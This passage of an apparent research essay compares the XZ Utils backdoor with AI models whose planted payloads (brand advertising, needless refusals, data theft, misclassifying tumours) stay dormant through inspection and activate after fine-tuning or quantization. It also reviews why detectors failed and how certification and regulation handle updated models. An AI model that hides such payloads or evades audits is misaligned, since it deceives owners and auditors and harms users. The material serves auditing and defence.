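Planned checks did find the memory errors. Freund's automated PostgreSQL tests, which used Valgrind, started failing around 27 February, three days after the release of 5.6.0 and a month before he discovered the backdoor. He couldn't work through the obfuscated build scripts in the time he had, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix the problem. He isn't sure he would have found the backdoor in March if he hadn't remembered that warning. Luck therefore explains less of this discovery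 than people usually say, because a routine test raised an alarm within days, although for a month nobody with enough time and suspicion investigated it fully.

The payload caused the slowdown by searching memory for the functions it needed. It did this whenever sshd started a process that met the conditions, even if the attacker never connected. The slowdown resembles the warning that exposed event-stream. A symptom like this is less likely in a language model, because a model with a planted behaviour does the same number of multiplications for each piece of text as a clean model of the same design. Timing the model would therefore not reveal the behaviour.

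Freund also suspects that the proposed change to systemd hurried the attacker, and that a less rushed version might not have been slow. Nobody can confirm this without knowing the attacker's plans. If he is right, developers who were trying to reduce the code loaded into sshd, with no particular threat in mind, helped expose the backdoor.

### Why the usual checks passed

Code review was unlikely to catch the crucial parts. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) points out. Collin still read much of what Tan submitted. In his notes on Tukaani, he mentions fixing a memory leak, reversing changes he disliked, and accepting additions he thought useless after Tan kept insisting. But he could not read the test data. A commenter on LWN wrote that proper vetting would have meant asking where the files came from, getting instructions for regenerating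 them, and confirming that the results matched. The commenter added that overworked maintainers have a hard time doing this.

Reviewers also missed one piece of sabotage in plain text. Landlock is a Linux feature that limits what a program may do, and the XZ build scripts enable it only if a tiny test program compiles. In late February Tan put a stray full stop into that program, so it failed to compile on every machine and the scripts never enabled Landlock. Cox notes that the commit lists Collin as the person who applied it, and thinks that Collin probably overlooked the dot. Collin found no sign that anybody had forged his name on commits, which supports Cox's account. The missing equals sign in the 2003 attack on Linux was just as small, but an automatic comparison had already flagged that file for people to examine.

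The release signatures were valid. Jia Tan was authorized to make the releases and signed them with Tan's own key, so anyone who verified the signature on 5.6.0 correctly learned that the file came from Tan and had not been altered after signing.

The project's own tests passed because compression still worked. Collin points out that the test script tries to decompress every file in the folder whose name fits a pattern, which includes the two new files in 5.6.0 that hid the payload, although Freund wrote that no test used them. The tests checked how the software handled these files, but not what else the files contained.

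OSS-Fuzz was also a weaker check than it had been. According to *Closing the Chain* (2025), Tan had replaced the project's main contact address there. In July 2023 Tan had the service stop testing the start-up mechanism that the backdoor later used, citing a conflict with a memory-checking tool. Cox accepts that the request may have been innocent. The change probably made little difference, because the backdoor needed a package build and a running sshd, and OSS-Fuzz's tests of a compression library would have had no reason to include either.

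Valgrind reported errors, and Tan gave an explanation for them. On 8 March Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection. The next day Tan replaced the two test files, saying the originals had come from random data on Tan's machine and the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The new files contained the repaired payload. Anyone who reran Valgrind on 5.6.1 and saw no errors could reasonably have stopped investigating. Similarly, when an auditor reports an anomaly in a model and the supplier sends back a version without it, the auditor still doesn't know what caused the anomaly.

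The distributions' packaging process was the very thing the backdoor was waiting for. Packagers took the signed archive and built it in the standard way, which met the condition that a private build would have missed. Some packagers regenerate a project's build scripts instead of trusting the supplied copies, but that would probably not have helped. A developer on a Fedora Project mailing list found that the regeneration tool keeps whichever copy has the higher version number, and the attacker had given the altered script a very high one. The commenter on LWN also noted that there was no tool for verifying that a release matched its repository. (Reproducible builds would not have filled this gap by themselves, since two people building the same archive would both have got the backdoor.)

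The delay before software moves from unstable and testing editions to stable ones limited the damage. Nobody designed it to catch this kind of attack, but it meant that Freund, who was running Debian's unstable edition, found the backdoor before it reached most production servers.

### A maintainer with too much to do

Collin's workload gave the attacker a way in. He had told the mailing list that his resources were too limited and that something would have to change. The obvious remedy was a second maintainer, and Tan was offering to become one. Przymus and Durieux trace how documentation, translations, code review, releases and user support moved from Collin to Tan over two years. Each handover saved Collin time but also left him with one less occasion to look closely at the project.

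It's hard to say what the project's maintainer should have noticed. Przymus and Durieux note that, in hindsight, Tan spent an unusual amount of time on the project and worked on every part of it, but so do the best volunteers, and treating them all as suspects would drive them away. Freund said that maintainers constantly get guilt-inducing messages, but that pressure to give up control is "a pretty big warning flag".

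Other projects have faced similar approaches. On 15 April 2024, Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) reported in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had intercepted what they considered a credible takeover attempt after a series of suspicious emails. According to The Record, nobody who wrote to the foundation got privileged access, and the project had security policies. This is only one case, and the emails may have been less skilful than Tan's two years of useful work, but it suggests that refusing access is easier when a project has rules to point to and the decision doesn't rest with one tired person.

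XZ Utils had two maintainers in February 2024, and the one who made the release was the attacker. A project page that lists two maintainers is therefore weak evidence of how many people check a release. An auditor of a model likewise needs to know how many people, independent of whoever produced the file, have examined it.

### What Collin's review found

After the disclosure, Collin reviewed Tan's work commit by commit. He published a first draft of his notes on 15 April 2024 and version 1.0 on 29 May, together with clean releases. The notes cover December 2022 to March 2024, and the most common entry is "OK". Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have required dropping eight commits. Collin had already removed the start-up mechanism that Jansen contributed, so he did not need to decide whether the commits for that mechanism were sound.

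Collin also checked the archives of Tan's five earlier releases, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found no malicious content. Apart from files that the release process normally generates or updates, they matched the repository. He regenerated the compiled translation files and got identical copies. The PDF manuals were harder to verify because they contain timestamps and vary with the tools that produce them, so he checked only that they looked normal and were about the right size. He did not review the folder of GitHub settings.

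Before the release of 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the files in Tan's archive had the wrong ownership and permission data. The simplest explanation was that Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Tan wouldn't admit this, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin made an archive himself, compared the two, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. If Collin had repeated the comparison a few months later on 5.6.0, two releases on in the main series, it should have shown the altered build script. It is less certain that he would have recognised the script as malicious, because it was one of several that the packaging process adds. He had checked the 5.4.5 archive because its metadata looked wrong, and an attacker who took more care over the metadata would have given him no reason to.

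The review is limited because one person did most of it, and he had already missed things in the same code. But few people knew the code better, he was now looking for malice, and many more people read the code after the scandal. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people interacting with the project after the disclosure, compared with 19 active developers in the final phase before it. A long-standing contributor has since become the second maintainer.

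### What remains unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan. Kaspersky's Securelist calls the name "likely a fictitious identity" and describes the operation as patient and planned but somewhat clumsily executed. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* argues that the attack's sophistication points to a nation state. That is a reasonable guess given the time and skill involved, but it is based on the style of the attack rather than any evidence linking it to a government.

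Attempts to identify Jia Tan from the repository have made little progress. Colomar (2024) looked for clues in the commit history in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. Two days later, in an exchange with Jacob Bachmeyer, he acknowledged a mistake in his analysis of the timestamps. Collin has mundane explanations for some of the odd time zones that people took as clues. He and Tan sometimes agreed to record a commit under the other's name, and ordinary editing of the history can reset commit dates.

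Some technical questions also remain open. Landlock restricts the xz command and does not affect the route through sshd, so the attacker may have sabotaged it to prepare for something else. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, said the second version of the backdoor also seemed to search for more test files with a particular signature, possibly so that the attacker could extend it later. Collin has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and what people can learn from it, but in August 2026 his website still gave no date for it.

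## Experiments in which a model passes inspection and misbehaves after an update

Building a package activated the XZ backdoor. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is an update, usually fine-tuning. A growing number of experiments show that this routine step can activate a payload. Researchers for years treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence against backdoors, and it sometimes works as one.

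### The belief that fine-tuning cleans a model

Further training on clean data may eventually make a model stop responding to a backdoor's trigger, because the weights change and the data contain no examples of the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, gives this reasoning, and several experiments support it. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model removed backdoors within a few epochs, or passes through the training data. That result applied to users who had downloaded an encoder, the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and were training a classifier on top of it. These users have to fine-tune anyway, so the defence adds no work. In transfer learning, where the user adapts a finished model to a new task, ordinary fine-tuning did not always remove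 the backdoor.

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues taught a version of Google's Gemini Nano language model with 1.8 billion weights to answer one particular programming request with encryption code that contained a key of the attacker's choosing. After further fine-tuning on harmless programming examples, no part of the key appeared in the model's answers. This result is encouraging, but the test looked only for that key, so a model that still wrote the insecure code with a different key would have counted as clean. Lin and colleagues contrast their result with Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived safety training.

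Other results are mixed. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers fine-tuned classifiers of German road signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. One kind of backdoor faded slowly and another disappeared after a single epoch, but a backdoor in the network's design rather than its weights remained. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. They survived even when the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with every malicious example removed.

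*Fine-Pruning* (2018) offers an explanation for such failures. The neurons that carry a backdoor may stay inactive on clean data. Training adjusts a weight according to its effect on the error, so training on clean data barely changes those neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) likewise found that plain fine-tuning often leaves the weights too close to their starting values to remove the backdoor.

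All these backdoors were active before the update, however, and researchers disagreed about how much of them would survive fine-tuning. Even if the backdoors survived, an auditor could reasonably assume that fine-tuning on harmless data would not give a model a backdoor it had not shown before.

### Latent backdoors

An early exception, *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019), described a "latent" backdoor, whose target is something the released model cannot yet recognise. Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, and a company adapts it to recognise its own staff. The attacker wants to pass as a particular employee. Before the adaptation, the model has no label for that employee, so testing its answers cannot reveal that the trigger, a small square in the corner of the picture, leads to that label. Once the company adds the employee, the model identifies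 anyone whose picture has the square as that employee.

On four tasks, the adapted models gave the attacker's answer for 96.6% to 100% of pictures with the trigger. Three of the four were as accurate on ordinary pictures as models adapted from a clean original. The fourth, a face recogniser, was 91.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for its clean counterpart. Yao and colleagues also considered an attacker who targets several politicians and waits to see which one wins an election. With nine targets in one model, the trigger still worked 60% of the time.

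But the backdoor worked only if the company retrained just the last layers of the network, as the publishers of such models commonly advised. In a 16-layer face recogniser with the backdoor in layer 14, also retraining any earlier layer cut the backdoor's success rate to zero. Thorough fine-tuning therefore removed the backdoor, but it needed more data than many companies would have, and accuracy fell when data were scarce.

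### DeferBad and image classifiers

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) built image classifiers that handle pictures containing a trigger normally until someone fine-tunes the model. In this attack, which they call DeferBad, the payload activates only after an update and only on pictures with the trigger.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Shin and Park held back 5,000 clean pictures for the fine-tuning stage, in which they played the part of the model's owner. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. For a ResNet18 network with a small patch of pixels as the trigger, the rate rose from 0.07% at inspection to 94.07% after fine-tuning on clean pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 94.90% to 95.28%, so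 the owner would have thought the update a success. For five other combinations of network and trigger, the attack success rate started below 1% and ended between 48.54% and 93.23%.

Results varied much more on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attack success rate on ResNet18 rose from 0.04% to 82.16% with an invisible trigger, but only from 0.46% to 32.70% with the patch. On another design, EfficientNet-B0, the update did not activate the patch backdoor. The rate was 0.34% before the update and 0.04% after it, though it reached nearly 30% when Shin and Park fine-tuned every layer instead of leaving four fixed. The choice of data also mattered. In tests with lightly compressed pictures, the rate with the patch rose from 6.76% to 97.41% on ResNet18 but stayed at zero on a third design, VGG16.

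Shin and Park then tested the ResNet18 version with the patch using seven published methods for finding or removing backdoors. All seven had worked on an ordinary backdoor with the same kind of trigger. Four of them give the model a score, and a higher score is more suspicious.

| Method | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | DeferBad before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (on CIFAR-10) | 0.778 | 4.02 | 0.672 |
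| Scale-Up | 0.307 | 1.0 | 0.291 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.119 | 1.0 | 0.105 |
| RCS | 1.49 | 6.62 | 3.43 |

Neural Cleanse, Scale-Up and IBD-PSC rated the compromised model slightly less suspicious than the clean one. RCS gave it more than twice the clean model's score but about half that of an ordinary backdoor, so detection would depend on the auditor's threshold. STRIP, which measures how certain a model is about disturbed copies of a picture, found nothing suspicious. GradCAM draws heat maps of the areas a model relies on, and by eye the compromised model's maps looked almost the same as the clean model's.

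The seventh method, Fine-Pruning, is meant to repair a model, not to detect an attack. It removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, then fine-tunes the rest. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was still around 40% after Fine-Pruning, however many neurons Shin and Park removed. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell almost to zero as they removed more.

The detectors' failure is unsurprising, because most of them look for a trigger's effect on the model's output, and before the update the trigger had hardly any. Shin and Park ran the detectors only then, so their results don't show whether the same tools would have caught the backdoor once the update had activated it. They also found that a latent backdoor of the 2019 kind is easier to notice in advance than DeferBad's. A model with a latent backdoor was unusually confident about certain classes when shown pictures with the trigger, even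 before anyone adapted it, whereas the output of a DeferBad model hardly changed.

### Advertising and refusals in language models

Gloaguen and colleagues produced the same pattern in language models. They planted a "McDonald" payload in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-2, which has nearly three billion. In their main experiments this payload needed no keyword, and after the update the brand name appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. A different payload made the models refuse harmless requests with a superficial excuse.

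The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on public datasets: AlpacaGPT4 (general instructions with helpful answers), CodeAlpaca (programming exercises), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics problems) and PubMedQA (medical questions). The table gives the share of answers that showed the planted behaviour on about 1,500 unrelated test questions. Because every model refuses some requests, the refusal results include, in brackets, the figure for a clean control model after the same fine-tuning. In the advertising tests, the control models never exceeded 0.1%.

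| Payload and model | Before the update | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.4% | Not reported | 7.7% | 74.4% | 92.3% |
| Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | Left out |
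| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | Left out |

(Gloaguen and colleagues left the medical data out of the refusal tests because the answer format it taught the models caused too many errors in the AI model that judged the answers.)

Gloaguen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a popular dataset of general instructions activated neither the advertising nor the refusal payload in either model they tested. They explain that the dataset consists of normal, helpful answers, which train the model directly against both behaviors. An auditor who used this dataset for a trial fine-tuning would have cleared all of the compromised models. Fine-tuning the Llama model on programming exercises also failed to activate the refusal payload.

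The same exercises had a smaller effect in Phi-2, where refusals rose from 4.6% to 8.7%. In the control model, refusals fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, so the new data evidently made a clean model more willing to answer. An owner who saw only the rise in Phi-2 might attribute it to chance or to the new data.

The researchers also trained the 3-billion-weight model in the table to be better at Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. It scored 0.48 on a Galician benchmark, compared with 0.42 for the version without the payload or the extra training, so someone who needed a Galician model would have had a good reason to download it.

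Planting the payload did cost the other models some ability. The advertising version of Phi-2 scored 66.5 on a set of science questions, ten points below its clean counterpart. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the losses small enough for such models to go unnoticed on public leaderboards. That is plausible, because somebody who downloads a stranger's model usually has no clean twin to compare it with. (They also tested a payload that removes a model's safeguards, but fine-tuning weakens safeguards in clean models too, which makes those results harder to interpret.)

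### Other kinds of update and other payloads

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on vision models that does not require the attacker to know the owner's task in advance. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning activated the backdoor on various datasets.

Another attack, BadBone, stays dormant until someone adapts the model to a new task through prompt learning, a lightweight method. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

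Zhan and colleagues tested models of roughly 4 to 8 billion weights that misbehave after quantization, pruning or merging. The attack success rate reached at least 20% in 137 of 156 configurations. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) instead examines backdoors that activate when an owner makes a model "unlearn" particular training examples, as might happen after a person asks a company to delete their data.

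The payload can also steal data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the publisher of a compromised model could recover up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions in an owner's private fine-tuning data by querying the fine-tuned model, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions.

Advertising in a chat is at least visible to the reader. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) examines the threat in AI agents, where the planted behaviour can affect tool calls and other actions a computer executes.

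### How much the experiments prove

Most of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) also presents a new attack, but it first retests four older ones on vision models, including latent backdoors and a version of Gloaguen and colleagues' language-model method. The older attacks often failed when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a new task. With satellite pictures and a ResNet-50 network, the latent backdoor's success rate after the update was about 2%. The version of Gloaguen and colleagues' method had a success rate of 97% before the update and 22% after it, the opposite of what its designers intended.

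This result shows that success in one setting is a poor guide to success in another. It doesn't refute the language-model results, because Gloaguen and colleagues designed their method for a different kind of model, and researchers presenting a new attack have little incentive to tune older ones carefully.

Jin and colleagues' own attack reached success rates of up to 97% after fine-tuning. In one test, a classifier had to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. They fine-tuned it on clean images from three hospitals and then tested it on images from a fourth. Adding the trigger changed the classifier's answer to "no tumour" for about 72% of the images that did contain one. Some payloads in this field could therefore do serious harm, although nobody has used this one on a patient.

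The attacker has to guess roughly what data the owner will fine-tune on, at least with this method. A backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers succeeded 45% of the time when the owner fine-tuned on similar photographs, but only 0.04% of the time with handwritten digits.

Jin and colleagues also tested seven defences, some of them the same as Shin and Park's, and ran several after the update. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models but identified the wrong classes. A second detector, DECREE, flagged none. Three repair methods either left much of the backdoor in place or suppressed it only until the next round of clean fine-tuning, and a filter for suspicious inputs rejected at least 79% of clean pictures. The only defence that worked well in this test was CLIP-Inspector, which is limited to a family of vision models called CLIP. It flagged all five compromised CLIP models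 and cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.15% while keeping accuracy at about 95%.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Gloaguen and colleagues describe their own scenarios as "mostly proofs of concept", and a misplaced brand name does little harm. It is unclear whether a more complicated payload, such as subtly insecure code, would be as inactive before an update and activate as reliably after it. The simulated owners were fairly realistic, since they used popular datasets and nearly the default settings of a common software library. But the rates depend on those settings, and a real attacker could not adjust the attack after seeing what owners chose. The attacker would also have to persuade people to download the model.

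The biggest gap in these experiments is probably model size. Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at 3 billion weights because their method needs more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, a limit that would matter less to a well-funded attacker. Zhan and colleagues tested models with up to about 8 billion weights, and the data-theft experiment went up to 32 billion. No published experiment is known to have planted an update-activated backdoor in a model as large as those the leading AI companies sell. There is little reason to think that size alone would protect larger models. The data-theft attack reproduced the owner's questions more accurately from the 32-billion-weight model than from the smallest one tested, which had 3 billion. However, this is a single study of an unusual payload.

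Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, and nobody has publicly reported a real case of the other update-activated backdoors. As with hidden code in ordinary software, the lack of public cases is weak reassurance. An owner whose model began to mention hamburgers after an update would suspect the new data first, and without a control model would have no good way to rule the data out.

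## Deciding what an audit's verdict covers and when it expires

Before running any tests, an auditor has to decide what the verdict will cover. An auditor could have tested one of the models that Gloaguen and colleagues released, found nothing wrong and truthfully reported that. Once the owner fine-tuned the model, the verdict would have described a file that nobody was using any more.

### What to fix before testing

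The auditor first records exactly which files are under audit. A model's name isn't enough, because a publisher can upload a new file under the old name, and one name often covers versions at several precisions. A cryptographic hash identifies the exact file, because it is a short string calculated from the file's contents and changes if even one bit changes. A downloaded model usually consists of several files, including settings and the table that converts text into numbers, and each needs its own hash. If the model runs on a supplier's servers and the customer only sends it questions, the auditor has no file to hash, so the verdict can cover only how the service behaved on the days of the test.

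The auditor also needs a list of expected updates and who will make them. A hospital might plan to fine-tune a model on its discharge letters and then quantize it to 4 bits. The list should also include changes made by others, since a hosting company may quantize the model to save money and a supplier may release a new version every few months. The auditor can do a trial run of the hospital's fine-tuning in advance, but can't do the same for the supplier's next release.

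Finally, the verdict should make a claim narrow enough to test, such as "The model does not put brand names into its answers to staff questions," because tests cannot support a claim as broad as "The model is safe." Readers can also see from the narrow wording which harms nobody looked for.

### The gap between the tested model and the updated one

Evidence about a model is evidence about its updated version only if some further argument connects the two.

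The surest approach is to apply the update, test the resulting file and deploy that same file. The test results then apply directly to the updated model, U(M), and the only remaining gap is the usual one, that the tests did not cover every possible input. The owner has to deploy the tested file itself because a second training run on the same data usually produces slightly different weights.

Testing a similar update takes less work, but the auditor then has to argue that it is similar enough, and that argument can fail. Gloaguen and colleagues found that fine-tuning their Phi-2 model on general instructions left the advertising payload dormant, while fine-tuning the same model on mathematics problems activated it. Nobody would have known beforehand which of the two tests would better predict the effect of fine-tuning on, say, legal documents.

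An update that moves the weights only slightly may still change the model's behaviour a lot. For a small network and a particular input, researchers can sometimes prove a limit on how far the behaviour can move, but nobody has a useful limit for everything a large language model might do. Without a proof, the assumption that a small update has a small effect is an intuition, and the quantization experiments are a reason not to rely on it.

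The remaining ways to rule out a payload are to show that nobody had the opportunity to plant one, which requires a trustworthy record of the model's training, or to read the weights well enough to know that they contain none, which nobody can yet do.

### How software certification treats change

Governments and large companies often buy security products that an independent laboratory has evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard. These products need frequent patches, and repeating the whole evaluation after each one would cost too much. The procedure for avoiding this repetition is called assurance continuity. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the CCDB, the body that maintains the rules, describes it step by step.

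The developer analyses the effect of a change and sends a report to the authority that certified the product. If the authority agrees that the change is minor, the developer's own testing is usually enough, and the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing. A major change goes to an independent evaluator, who reuses earlier results that still apply and retests the rest. The product then gets a new certificate.

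Whether a change is major depends on how it affects the reasons for trusting the product. CCDB points out that a change to a very small part can greatly affect those reasons, and that a widespread change may not affect them at all. It offers no fixed method for telling major changes from minor ones, and a bug fix can be either. In one of its examples, a developer changes the source code of a product certified at EAL1, the lowest level. The change is minor because it leaves the documents that support the certificate unchanged.

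By that test, an auditor who relied on a model's behaviour should treat fine-tuning or quantization as a major change. All the evidence consists of answers that one set of weights produced. Either process replaces those weights and so affects all of the evidence.

Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, asks developers to compare each new version with the originally certified version as well as the previous one. A model that its owner retrains a little every month could likewise drift far from the audited version, even if each change looked harmless.

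CCDB assumes that the authorities have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" and in the evidence the developer supplies. This is sensible when the danger is an honest mistake, but it leaves the process open to sabotage. Jia Tan's false explanation for replacing the XZ test files was in effect an impact report. Whoever supplies a model update therefore shouldn't decide whether it is minor.

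Certificates also expire. Developers can generally add minor versions to a certificate for up to two years after certification, though the authority may shorten or extend this period. In Japan, approval of a new version does not change the original expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

A separate procedure, re-assessment, covers a product that has not changed while attackers have improved. The original laboratory updates its list of possible weaknesses and repeats its penetration tests where necessary. If the product still resists attack and the owner publishes the result, the certificate stays valid for longer. If it fails and the owner keeps the result private, the authority treats the certificate as no longer valid. These details come from the 2021 rules. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, now follows a 2024 version, and its *Assurance Continuity*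 (2025) describes the same choice between maintaining a certificate and re-evaluating the product.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a device's software regularly can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original marketing application, which avoids the delay of a new application each time. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

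Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Other modifications may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024), and the current version dates from August 2025.

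This is a good pattern for a model audit. Before anyone has an interest in a particular result, the owner and auditor agree on the updates, the tests that each updated model must pass and the consequences of failing. But ordinary validation measures whether a retrained device is still accurate, and that can miss a backdoor. Normal microscope images would not have exposed the backdoor in Jin and colleagues' tumour classifier, because the backdoor needed a trigger in the picture.

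### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and imposes extra duties for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they meet the extra duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

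Companies that sign the code promise a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training that alters the model's capabilities or tendencies, and giving the model new tools. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

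For its most capable models, a company also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a set time or a set amount of training.

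These rules are fairly demanding, but they are somewhat circular for a dormant payload. The company reassesses the model when it has reason to think the model's behaviour has materially changed. If an update has activated a payload that responds only to a rare keyword, the light tests will probably show no change, and the company will have no reason to reassess it.

Most organisations that fine-tune a model did not make it, and different rules apply to them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects few current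 modifications to reach that threshold. For those that do, the duties are mostly to document the modification, but modifying one of the most advanced models this much also brings the risk-assessment duties.

An ordinary fine-tuning run falls far below the threshold. The Commission gives 10²³ operations as typical for training a model with a billion weights, and the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²². A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens would then take 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁶, operations, less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. Simple rounding to lower precision involves no training.

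The European Commission set the threshold to decide who should carry a provider's legal duties, and its *General FAQ* presents the exemption of most fine-tuning as a way to support innovation. Fine-tuning that creates no new legal duties for an owner can still introduce new risk.

The guidelines could also mislead auditors about which versions a verdict covers. When the original provider further trains, merges or quantizes its model, the Commission regards the result as the same model. This usefully keeps the provider's duties in force. But under this reading, the 16-bit and 4-bit versions in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment would count as one model, although only the 4-bit version regularly produced the planted brand name.

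The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new check against its requirements after a substantial modification. It exempts changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the outset, much as the FDA's scheme does. The duties for many of these systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

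A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act could help auditors. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, when someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, the original provider must hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has expressly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one.

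### Company policies and US testing

Leading AI companies set their own rules for when to retest a model. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies, so an auditor has to check the version in force when the model was released.

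The accumulation rule resembles the one for minor changes under the Common Criteria. Computation is a reasonable guide to dangerous new abilities, which these companies were watching for in their own models, but it is a poor guide to whether an update has activated a planted payload.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that, under the order behind the framework, companies are asked to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern the models' hacking abilities. A model that scores low on these tests can still contain a dormant payload.

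The public can't tell how the White House's voluntary AI testing framework treats a modified model. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Even if testing is mandatory in practice, an auditor can't rely on a government test without knowing which file the government tested and what it tested for.

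### Three possible scopes

No published rule for general-purpose models requires the typical owner of a fine-tuned model to test it for a dormant payload, so the owner and auditor have to choose the audit's scope themselves.

| Scope | What the auditor does | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file only | Tests one exact file | One round of tests | Every altered copy, and inputs nobody tried |
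| This file plus listed updates | Carries out each update and tests each result, alongside a control model | Grows with every combination of updates | Updates off the list, different data or settings, and inputs nobody tried |
| Every later version | Would have to show that no harmless update can activate anything | Beyond any known method of testing | Everything, unless the record of the model's training is complete and true |

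An audit can't truthfully conclude that every later version of a trainable model will be safe, even if the model has no dormant payload. Anyone can make such a model harmful by training it on harmful examples. Restricting the verdict to harmless updates makes it meaningful, but there is no limit to the number of such updates, and a tester can try only a few.

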